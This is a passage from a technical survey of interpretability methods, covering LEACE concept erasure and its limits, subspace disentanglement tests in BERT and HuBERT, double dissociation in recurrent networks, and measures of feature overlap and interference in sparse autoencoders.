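Here μ is the mean activation. The matrix W *whitens* the activations, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. P projects onto the directions in which whitened activations covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Among all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that remove the covariance with the labels, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. In the example, LEACE moves activations by a mean squared distance of 1, while deleting the horizontal coordinate moves them by 2.

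The formula implies that a linear probe inside the LEACE subspace has access to the same information as one inside the discriminant analysis subspace. A linear probe outside the LEACE subspace has access to the same information as one applied after deleting the covariance directions. Naowarat and colleagues' results fit this. For profession in the language model BERT, LEACE and discriminant analysis both have 76.0% retention and 26.6% purity. LEACE and the covariance method both have 30.0% leakage, and their collateral damage is 15.1% and 15.2%, respectively.

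These measures therefore hardly distinguish LEACE from the covariance method, because the tester trains new probes after each edit. The later layers of a network, however, are not retrained after the edit. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured how well the model still predicted text. LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Spectral attribute removal, a covariance method that ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. It also omits the correction for the mean, which may account for some of the difference. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the model depends on part of speech, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the erasure method.

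### Where LEACE's guarantee ends

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear predictors do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The result covers all convex losses, including the standard loss for training probes. LEACE makes the class means equal only in the data used to fit it, so they still differ slightly in other data. A probe can use even a slight difference to predict the class if the difference lies along a direction in which activations vary little.

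Naowarat and colleagues observed this with recordings of 40 speakers. When they estimated the subspace and trained the probes on the same data, leakage of speaker identity was 2.7%, the best possible value. When they estimated the subspace on 40 other speakers, leakage was 54.4%.

Correlated concepts cause a different failure, which occurs even on the fitting data. Change the example so that 75% of French texts are formal and 75% of other texts are informal. LEACE now leaves the quantity f − 0.5z along (1, 1):

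| | Formal | Informal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Not French | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The averages are equal, as the theorem requires. But among formal texts alone, any threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 separates French from other texts perfectly, and some threshold also does so among informal texts.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports leakage of this kind in the embeddings of large pretrained models. After LEACE, probes could still read the erased attribute within groups of inputs that shared a task label. Their AUROC was 0.86–0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. An experiment by Belrose and colleagues is consistent with the same mechanism. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and applied an existing classifier for profession. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical difference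 between men and women in how often it classified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the difference rose to 0.158.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) adds two stricter tests, a separate linear probe trained within each task class and a non-linear probe. LEACE guarantees nothing about non-linear probes. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking such probes without destroying other information is intractable unless the data-generating process is known in detail.

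### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues used the same biographies, with labels for two genders and 28 professions. BERT, which is small and old by current standards, turned each biography into one vector. All values are percentages:

| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
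| | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| | Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| | *Best case* | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| | Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| | *Best case* | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

Retention can slightly exceed its best case because probes with fewer inputs sometimes generalize better.

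The gender subspace looks perfectly pure, but so does a random direction, because a single line can hardly distinguish 28 professions. Purity is therefore almost uninformative for a two-class concept when the other concept has many classes.

However, a probe still predicts gender from the LEACE subspace for profession with 73.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for guessing. Erasing profession raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, whereas erasing gender raises the error for profession by only about one percentage point. By these measures, disentanglement is not symmetric, so a tester has to check both concepts.

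Some of this overlap is unavoidable because gender and profession are correlated in these biographies. A subspace that encoded profession perfectly could not be perfectly pure, no matter how the network stored gender.

### Different subspaces for the same concept

Logistic regression and LEACE both produce a gender subspace with 99.3% retention. But gender can still be read with 98.7% accuracy after removing the logistic regression direction, compared with 58.6% after removing the LEACE direction. The rest of the space therefore contains nearly all the gender information that the logistic regression direction carries, and other directions can be used to read gender almost as well.

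An older erasure method, *iterative nullspace projection*, runs into this redundancy repeatedly. It trains a classifier, removes the classifier's directions, and repeats the process on what remains. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds to remove part of speech from BERT. This deleted 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common class. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions.

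Training can make the representation of a concept more redundant. After fine-tuning BERT to predict professions, Naowarat and colleagues found that a random subspace the same size as the profession subspace predicted profession as accurately as the whole activation, at 84.1%. Removing the subspace found by logistic regression also left accuracy at 84.1%. LEACE reduced it to 38.0%, compared with 30.0% for guessing.

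Several earlier studies inferred how concepts relate to each other from the geometry of subspaces chosen for high retention. Naowarat and colleagues object that another subspace with equally high retention might have a different geometry. They recommend interpreting a subspace's structure only if its leakage is also low. Even with low leakage, angles depend on the choice of inner product.

### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

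HuBERT is a speech model trained on unlabelled audio. Naowarat and colleagues tested whether it separates phones, the individual sounds of speech, from the identity of the speaker. They used 39 phone classes and the model's 11th layer. They estimated subspaces on 40 speakers, then trained and tested probes on 40 others. All values are percentages:

| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Collateral damage |
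|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| | LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| | Random | 57.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 22.5 |
| | *Best case* | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
| Speakers | Logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| | LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| | Random | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 12.4 |
| | *Best case* | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

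With LEACE, the two concepts are well disentangled. The phone and speaker subspaces each carry little information about the other concept, and removing either subspace barely affects the other concept. Low damage alone isn't enough to show disentanglement, because removing a random subspace also does little damage. But removing a random subspace fails to remove the target concept, while LEACE reduces phone accuracy from 87.8% to 29.6% and leaves speaker identity nearly intact.

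The speaker subspace has high purity and low collateral damage but doesn't fully contain speaker identity. Speaker accuracy is only 48.9% inside the subspace and still 54.4% outside it. Naowarat and colleagues found that 40 speakers were not enough to estimate a well-contained speaker subspace with LEACE in any layer of HuBERT. Disentanglement and containment are therefore separate properties.

More speakers and more dimensions help with containment, at a price. With subspaces estimated from 1,172 speakers, the LEACE results were:

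| Dimensions of speaker subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

When the speaker subspace has 500 of the activation's 768 dimensions, a probe classifies phones with 69.8% accuracy inside the subspace and 82.9% outside it, so HuBERT stores much of the phone information redundantly. No subspace size gives good values on all four measures. Naowarat and colleagues expect similar trouble with any concept with an open-ended list of classes, such as faces or languages, because the tester must estimate the subspace from a sample of the classes.

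### Double dissociation

To test whether a network uses the information a probe can read, a researcher can remove a subspace while the network runs and see which tasks fail. Neuroscientists apply the same logic to brain injuries. If damage to one region impairs only speech, speech may just be the more fragile ability. But if damage to another region impairs only vision, fragility can't explain both results. Neuroscientists call this pair of results a *double dissociation*.

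Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, test networks for double dissociations. They transform each activation h into z = Qh and divide the coordinates of z into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. They allow three kinds of transformation Q, each a special case of the next:

- **Reordering units.** Q only changes the order of the coordinates, so each block is a set of neurons.
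- **Rotation.** Each block is a subspace in any orientation, but the blocks must be perpendicular.
- **General linear map.** Q can be any invertible matrix with a bounded *condition number*, the ratio of its greatest stretching to its least. The blocks may meet at oblique angles, as they do in LEACE.

The most restrictive kind of transformation that separates the two computations shows how the network arranges them. For example, the rotated code that scores 0 on DCI disentanglement would separate only once rotation is allowed.

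In their main experiments, Saha and colleagues used small recurrent networks with 256 units. They trained Q together with a linear readout for each block, so that each block contained enough information for its own task. They then ran the network on new trials. At every time step, they applied Q, set one block to zero and mapped the result back with the inverse of Q. Their *double dissociation index* is:

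**index = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop** (or 0 if this is negative)

An intended drop is the accuracy lost on a task after removing that task's own block, and an unintended drop is the accuracy lost after removing the other block.

One network type received noisy evidence about the motion and colour of a stimulus, plus a signal for which of the two to report. The results, averaged over ten networks, were:

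| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the unintended drops are 0.036 and 0.026. The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended drop, 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. A perfect dissociation would in principle have an index of 1, but these tasks have two possible answers, so a network reduced to guessing would lose only 0.372. The index is about three-quarters of that ceiling. Index values from tasks with different chance levels are therefore not directly comparable.

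Only a general linear map worked in these networks. Reordering and rotation gave an index near zero for every block size. Saha and colleagues also fitted a single direction to each variable by regression. The directions for motion and colour explained 77% and 76% of the variance in their variables and were nearly perpendicular, so a linear probe would identify them as good, separate features. However, removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which shows that the network's performance did not depend on them.

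### Results for tanh networks

Another set of recurrent networks learned 11 tasks at once. Earlier researchers had concluded that some of these networks lacked modules, because most units contributed to several tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that share no computation: pointing away from a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

| Activation function | Best-ranked units | Rotation | General linear map |
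|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh (limits each output to between −1 and 1) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, different neurons handled different tasks, so choosing neurons was enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh networks, removing the units that varied most with one task damaged the other task too much, and a trained reordering reached only 0.08. The tasks separated once the blocks could be subspaces. The softplus result also shows a limit of the training, since a general linear map includes every rotation and should do at least as well.

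For large pretrained models, the evidence is weaker. Saha and colleagues trained subspaces for content and style in vision models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. They tested each subspace by *retrieval*, checking whether an input's nearest neighbours within it shared the intended property. In Swin-Base, a vision model, the style subspace retrieved 16.1 times as many style matches as the content subspace with a general linear map, 7.2 times as many with a rotation and 1.1 times as many with a reordering. ResNets, an older family of vision models, showed little separation of style with any map.

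In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the syntactic subspace was also better than the semantic one at retrieving sentences with the same structure. The result for meaning is less striking because paraphrases often share words. The researchers did not test how the model behaves after a subspace is removed in either domain, but they name this test as a next step. The retrieval results show that a linear map can sort the information, but not that the model relies on the two parts separately.

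### Could training the map create the separation?

Training rewards each map for separation, so the result might reflect the map more than the network. This worry is justified when the maps are unrestricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched to any neural network by some map. In experiments, the maps achieved near-perfect matches even in networks with random weights. The matches held on unseen test data, so testing on held-out data is necessary but not enough to rule out this problem.

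Limiting what a probe can learn helps, and random labels can show whether the limit is tight enough. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned each word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. Its high accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn random labels almost as well.

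A probe's accuracy on random labels depends partly on what the representation makes easy to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained model. A tester can also design the control to target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position in the text, so a real probe can't beat the control just by recognising position. Real probes still beat the shuffled-label probes by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B. A test of French against formality could similarly shuffle the French labels separately within the formal and informal texts.

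Saha and colleagues ran several controls on the motion and colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261 with the true labels and 0.010 with shuffled labels. Random maps with the same amount of stretching in each network averaged 0.0009. A flexible linear map alone therefore does not produce the dissociation.

Shuffled labels are an easy control, however, because they don't correspond to anything the network computes. Pairs of real tasks that share a computation are a harder test. Saha and colleagues paired the stronger-stimulus task with a version that added a delay, and with a version that added a cue about which input to use. The highest index over all block sizes and condition-number limits was 0.052 for softplus networks and 0.002 for tanh networks. The 0.70 and 0.47 for unrelated tasks are also the highest values over those settings, and the researchers used a stand-in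 for the index to choose among stages of training. These figures are therefore optimistic, but selection can't easily explain the large gap between unrelated and overlapping tasks, because it was applied to both.

The limit on the condition number matters more for retrieval than for ablation. Ablation sets a block to zero and maps back, which cancels any stretching within the blocks, so its effect depends only on which subspaces Q selects. Retrieval uses distances in the stretched space, where a map can enlarge a faint difference until it dominates the choice of neighbours. Some of the vision maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, which allows a lot of stretching. Saha and colleagues found separation across a wide range of condition numbers. When they shuffled the content and style labels, the two subspaces retrieved about the same number of matches as each other for each property,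 so stretching alone does not explain the separation.

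## Measuring overlap between directions

The overlap between two directions depends on the choice of *inner product*, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors and so determines lengths and angles. The usual choice is the dot product, which for two unit vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them. Stretching the space can change angles as well as distances, so it can also change the measured overlap.

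### The choice of inner product

Take the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866). Their cosine is 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart. Now apply the following map to every activation:

**(x, y) → (x − 0.577y, 1.155y)**

The map leaves a in place and moves b to (0, 1), which is perpendicular to a. If the next layer begins by undoing the map, the network's predictions stay the same. Cain also describes this change by keeping a and b where they are and replacing the dot product u·v with uᵀGv, where G = DᵀD and D is the matrix of the map. Under this new inner product, a and b are perpendicular.

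A suitable linear map can make any linearly independent set of directions perpendicular, but not an overcomplete set, which has more directions than dimensions. For example, the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane satisfy w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, and every linear map preserves this equation. If a map made w₁ perpendicular to both w₂ and w₃, w₁ would also be perpendicular to itself, which is impossible for a nonzero vector. A map can still redistribute the overlap. Sending the three directions to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) changes their cosines from −0.5 for every pair to 0, −0.71 and −0.71. In superposition, some directions therefore overlap in any coordinates, but the choice of coordinates affects which pairs do.

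The effect on real activations can be large. In one of Cain's image classifiers, a map with a condition number of 20 changed the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity for about 37% of activations.

Researchers have three main ways to fix the inner product.

Most work uses the dot product in raw coordinates, meaning the activations as the network computes them. One reason is that the choice of coordinates matters in many networks. Language models contain normalization layers, which divide an activation by its size in raw coordinates, so a later layer can't undo an arbitrary map. Cain's argument covers a linear layer that directly follows the representation, and he names normalization as a possible source of extra structure. Sparse autoencoders also depend on raw coordinates because their training minimizes squared error in them. A limitation of raw coordinates is that moving an activation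 by one unit can affect the network much more in one direction than in another.

**Whitening.** A tester can first whiten the activations, as LEACE does, so that their variance is the same in every direction. If two networks differ only by an invertible map, their whitened activations differ only by a rotation, so the cosine between two directions in one network equals the cosine between the corresponding directions in the other. But whitening can magnify noise. In Cain's network for handwritten digits, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest.

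Whitening can also remove the angle that the tester wanted to measure. Suppose an activation consists of only two features, along directions a and b, whose strengths have equal variance and correlation c. After whitening, the cosine between the two directions is −c whatever the original angle was, so it is 0 if the strengths are uncorrelated. When the features are linearly independent and account for the whole activation, whitened angles depend on how the feature strengths correlate in the data, not on how the network arranged the features.

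In 2024, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed choosing an inner product based on the meanings of concepts. Their **causal inner product** makes the directions of *causally separable* concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other, like the language and gender of the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They estimate the inner product by whitening a language model's *unembedding vectors*. The model has one of these vectors for each token in its vocabulary, and their dot products with the final activation determine its next-token predictions.

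The estimate assumes that separable concepts vary independently across the vocabulary. It uses no concept labels, so a researcher can test it by checking whether labelled directions are perpendicular. Its advantage is that it relates directly to the model's output. But the vocabulary determines it only for the final layer, and under any inner product, the number of separable concepts with mutually perpendicular directions cannot exceed the layer's number of dimensions.

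Measuring the overlap between a reading vector and a feature direction doesn't require choosing an inner product. The two transform in opposite ways when coordinates change, so their dot product stays the same. Shi and colleagues therefore keep two tables of overlaps, one between pairs of feature directions and one between reading vectors and feature directions. Only the overlaps in the second table determine the cross-talk in a linear reading.

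### Cosine, coherence and total overlap

The measures below use raw coordinates, as do the studies that report them. A dictionary of 16,384 directions, an ordinary size for a sparse autoencoder, has about 134 million pairwise cosines, so researchers need to summarize them.

*Mutual coherence*, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. It gives a worst-case guarantee. If at most k features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, the cross-talk in any dot-product reading is at most kμ. Coherence also has a minimum, the *Welch bound*. For d unit vectors in m dimensions:

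**μ ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))**

Among three directions in a plane, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two is at least 0.5, which is reached when they are 120 degrees apart. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, it is at least 0.035.

Even this small number makes the guarantee useless for a typical sparse autoencoder. With 40 active features, each of strength 1, the worst-case cross-talk kμ is at least 1.4, which is larger than the strengths being measured. This worst case occurs only if every overlap has the maximum size and shifts the reading in the same direction. If every overlap is 0.035 and the signs vary independently, the typical cross-talk is about √40 × 0.035 = 0.22.

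Shi and colleagues stress that this limits the guarantee, not every possible readout. They also review a more general result about how many dimensions are needed to recover every combination of k active features. For a single linear map, the number grows almost as fast as k². If the directions are suitable, a decoder that searches for a small set of active features for each input needs a number that grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

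Another summary is the *total squared overlap*, which adds the squared cosines of all ordered pairs of different directions. For d directions in m dimensions, it is at least d(d − m)/m, which is 1.5 for three directions in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart reach this minimum, since each of the six ordered pairs contributes 0.25.

For uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, the total squared overlap equals the total expected squared error when each feature is read by dot product. A better readout reduces this error without changing the directions. Multiplying each of the three reading vectors by 2/3 lowers the total error from 1.5 to 1, the minimum for any linear readout, because the reduction in cross-talk outweighs the error from reading every feature a third too low.

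### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Coherence describes the worst pair, while *feature capacity* assigns a number to every feature:

**Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²**

The sum includes the overlap of wᵢ with itself. For unit vectors, the capacity is one divided by the sum of squared cosines. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Each of the three directions 120 degrees apart has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3.

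| Arrangement | Dimensions | Cosines with the other features | Capacity of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular pair | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Opposite pair | 1 | −1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 2 | −0.5 (twice) | 2/3 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | −0.33 (three times) | 3/4 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 0.31 (twice), −0.81 (twice) | 2/5 | 2 |

The capacities never add up to more than the number of dimensions, so each one is like a share of those dimensions. Elhage and colleagues called the same quantity *feature dimensionality* and used it to identify the shapes in their toy networks. Shi and colleagues show that the two formulas are identical.

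Adam Scherlis and co-authors, who introduced the name "capacity" in 2022, worked out how a simple network should divide its dimensions among features. The most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and some in between may share. In their model, sharing helps only if the features produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. Sparse features usually do, because they are zero most of the time and occasionally large.

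Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use a similar budget to make a prediction about larger networks. They score each feature by how much of the variance in its best-aligned neuron it causes, compared with the other features mixed into that neuron. They assume that the total of these scores can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, and that a feature's importance falls off as a power of its rank. Under these assumptions, the number of well-isolated features grows more slowly than the network.

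The researchers counted neurons that respond alike in independently trained models, as a stand-in for isolated features. In language models of roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, doubling the number of neurons multiplied this count by only about 1.4 to 1.6. This slow growth supports the idea that models have a limited capacity for isolating features, but other mechanisms could also produce it, and the researchers did not measure overlap between directions.

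Capacity is a poor measure of how readable a feature is because squaring discards the sign of the overlap. Two features that point in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, and so do two features that point in the same direction. A threshold at zero can read the opposite pair correctly whenever only one feature is active, but no decoder can distinguish the features that share a direction, because both produce the same activation.

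Capacity also depends on the inner product. Mapping the three directions to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71) changes their capacities from 2/3 each to 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2. The sum falls below 2, although the network could still make the same predictions.

### Counting features by their activity

An alternative is to ask how many features a representation uses in practice. Leonard Bereska and co-authors proposed an answer in 2025, based on the activity of a sparse autoencoder. Their method adds up how strongly each latent fires over a data set and divides by the total for all latents. These shares, p₁, p₂ and so on, give the *effective number of features*:

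**F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)**

The exponent is the entropy of the shares, computed with natural logarithms. Four equally active latents give F = 4. Four latents with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6, because the first accounts for most of the activity. Dividing F by the number of dimensions estimates the number of features per dimension, and a result above 1 indicates superposition.

The measure doesn't require labels, but it depends on the dictionary. If two latents have equal shares, F is 2. If a larger dictionary splits one of them into two equally active latents, the shares become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and F rises to 2.8 even though the network has not changed. F doesn't depend on the decoder directions, so two latents with identical directions count as separate features.

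Shi and colleagues define a stricter count, the *packing degree*, as the number of overlapping features per dimension that a given type of decoder can read to a given accuracy. For two rare features that point in opposite directions along a line, the packing degree is 2 for a decoder with a threshold and 0 for a linear decoder that must explain more than half of each feature's variance. Applying the measure requires knowing the features and their directions, so it suits toy networks better than language models.

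### Weighting overlap by how features are used

A large cosine between two features matters little if they never occur together. Costa and Tolooshams therefore define *effective interference* as a product of three quantities:

**effective interference = cosine × co-activation rate × conditional magnitude**

The *co-activation rate* is the fraction of inputs on which both latents are active. The *conditional magnitude* is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Here is the calculation for two pairs:

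| | Cosine | Co-activation rate | Conditional magnitude | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.5 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.002 |
| Pair B | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 |

Pair B interferes five times as much as pair A, although the directions in pair B are 87 degrees apart and those in pair A are 60 degrees apart. Mutual coherence would rank pair A as the more overlapping pair.

The average can also mislead. When both latents of pair A are active, their interaction averages 0.5 × 4 = 2, compared with 0.05 for pair B. Pair A therefore poses a greater risk to a reading that must be correct on rare inputs. Costa and Tolooshams recommend keeping the three factors alongside their product, since a frequent weak interaction and a rare strong one can have the same value.

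Most pairs of latents are rarely active together. If an autoencoder with 16,384 latents activates 40 on each token and uses them all equally often, an average pair is active together on about 6 tokens in a million. In practice, some pairs co-activate more often than others, so an average cosine over all pairs mostly describes pairs that almost never co-activate.

### Constructive and destructive interference

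Effective interference also has a sign. The average squared length of the activation that the autoencoder rebuilds, which Costa and Tolooshams call its *energy*, splits into contributions from single latents and from pairs:

**energy = sum of single contributions + 2 × sum of effective interference over all pairs**

Suppose two latents with unit-length directions are always active at strength 1. If their cosine is 0.5, the squared length of their sum, or its energy, is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the cosine is −0.5, the energy is 1, and if it is 0, the energy is 2. Interference is *constructive* when it raises the energy above the value at zero cosine and *destructive* when it lowers it. When strengths can't be negative, as in most sparse autoencoders, the sign of the cosine determines which kind occurs.

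Neither name implies that the interference helps or harms. If an autoencoder splits a latent of strength 2 into two latents of strength 1 with the same direction, the rebuilt activation is identical, with a squared length of 4, but half of its energy now counts as constructive interference. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that their measure changes when latents split, and that it doesn't assess whether a latent is interpretable or affects the model's behaviour. The measure also uses dot products in raw coordinates, so stretching the whole space generally changes it, although rescaling a single latent doesn't.

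### How an autoencoder copes with overlap

How an autoencoder computes its latents affects how much overlap it can handle. In a *tied* autoencoder, the encoder computes each latent's value by taking the dot product of the activation with that latent's decoder direction. Suppose the activation is a + b, where a and b are the two directions 60 degrees apart. Each latent's value is then 1.5 instead of 1, because it includes half of the other direction's contribution, and the rebuilt activation is 50% too long. Training can fix this by moving a and b apart, subtracting a constant from each value (a *bias*), multiplying each value by a constant (a *gain*), or learning a separate encoder.

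| Encoder | Readings when a and b both have strength 1 | Readings when a has strength 1 and b has strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| Tied, bias of −0.5 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Tied, gain of 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1.7, 2.3 |
| Separate | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |

A bias or gain that works for one combination of strengths fails for another. Separate reading vectors, (1, −0.577) for a and (0, 1.155) for b, work for every combination. With more than two latents in a plane, no single set of reading vectors works for every combination, so a trained encoder has to trade accuracy on some combinations for accuracy on others.

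Costa and Tolooshams prove a limited result about the first remedy. In a tied autoencoder with unit directions and no bias, suppose an input activates exactly two latents, and their directions overlap. A small enough training step on that input moves the directions closer to perpendicular, unless the two latents contribute identical vectors. An input that activates only one of them has no such direct effect. Training should therefore separate pairs that often occur together and leave much of the other overlap in place.

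They tested this prediction on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from layer 8, with 16,384 latents of which about 40 were active on each token. They used four designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents:

- TopK keeps the 40 strongest latents for each token.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens.
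- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

During training, the squared overlap between all pairs rose, while the squared effective interference in the same networks fell from its peak. Someone looking only at the average squared cosine would likely conclude that the latents were interfering more and more. This comparison used three random starts, while the other comparisons used one.

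In tied autoencoders without a bias, pairs of latents with a high product of co-activation rate and magnitude had cosines close to 0 or slightly negative. More of these pairs had positive cosines when the autoencoder had a bias, a gain or a separate encoder. In autoencoders with separate encoders, the absolute sizes of constructive and destructive interference added up to about 40–50% of the energy, while the net effect was about 15–25%. Because the two kinds of interference partly cancel, latents could interact substantially even if the net effect were near zero.

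The encoders corrected for cross-talk in the predicted ways. When only a bias was added, the learned biases closely matched those that would cancel the average cross-talk, particularly for TopK and BatchTopK. With separate encoders, in the pairs of latents that interacted most, the reading vector of one latent was nearly perpendicular to the decoder direction of the other, even though their decoder directions overlapped. A high cosine between two decoder directions is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder confuses the two latents.

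Restricting the encoder also made reconstruction worse. The table shows the percentage of variance in the activations that each autoencoder failed to explain:

| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 11.8 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Tied with bias | 8.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Tied with gain | 9.1 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Separate | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

Adding a single bias per latent removes most of the gap. Among these autoencoders, the ones that allowed constructive overlap had better reconstruction, but the overlap may not have caused the improvement, because the added bias or gain can also help in other ways.

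Costa and Tolooshams found the same broad pattern in autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. Autoencoders that other researchers trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model, also had substantial effective interference, generally more than the ones Costa and Tolooshams trained. The other researchers' autoencoders had separate encoders and were trained differently, so the levels of interference aren't directly comparable.

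### The case for nearly perpendicular directions

The plain cosine matters again when a researcher edits activations. Effective interference covers only the combinations of features that occur in ordinary data, and an edit may create others. If a and b are never active together, their effective interference is 0, but adding one unit of a still raises the dot-product reading of b by 0.5.

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) train autoencoders to have nearly perpendicular decoder directions. They start from the principle that the mechanisms of a system should be independent, so that changing one doesn't alter the others. In their theory, an activation is an exact sum of features, and the model reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

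Changing one feature by δ then changes the reading of every other feature by δ times their cosine. Miller and colleagues compare the model's output after such a change with the output that would follow if only the intended feature had changed. They bound the average squared difference between the two probability distributions by a sum of two terms. One is the error that exists without any intervention, and the other is:

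**½ × A² × δ² × (d − 1) × (mean squared cosine)**

Here d is the number of features, and A is the largest factor by which the map from features to output scores can stretch a vector. Reducing the mean squared cosine lowers the bound.

For d directions in m dimensions, the Welch bound implies that (d − 1) times the mean squared cosine is at least d/m − 1. The autoencoder that Miller and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents and 2,304 dimensions, so this minimum is about 27. Even with the best possible arrangement of directions, changing one reading also changes the others, and the squares of those unintended changes add up to an average of about 27 times the square of the intended change. Each unintended change is typically about 2% of the intended one, so a threshold, which the bound doesn't take into account, could remove most of them.

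The bound is also very loose for strong interventions, because the squared difference between two probability distributions cannot exceed 2. Miller and colleagues set the new feature's strength to 200 in their experiments. For a change of that size, the second term alone exceeds 2 unless A is below about 0.002. The theorem gives a reason to reduce overlap but doesn't predict how much an intervention will improve.

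### Testing an orthogonality penalty

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a TopK autoencoder with 20 active latents on mathematical word problems. They added the squared dot products between decoder directions to the training loss, multiplied by a penalty strength λ. Comparing every pair would have taken too much computation, so they used a random sample of 1,024 latents at each step. They then inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, froze its decoder and fine-tuned the language model around it. All the information passing that layer went through the autoencoder.

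One autoencoder was trained for each of four penalty strengths. A stronger penalty reduced the overlap between directions and did not significantly change the model's accuracy on a standard set of word problems.

The intervention test used 12 latents that represented male first names and 30 problems about men or boys. Each intervention switched off the latent for the original name and switched on the latent for another, for 3,960 combinations in total. The answer contained the new name in 62.2% of cases without a penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. The model solved the problems about equally well in both cases.

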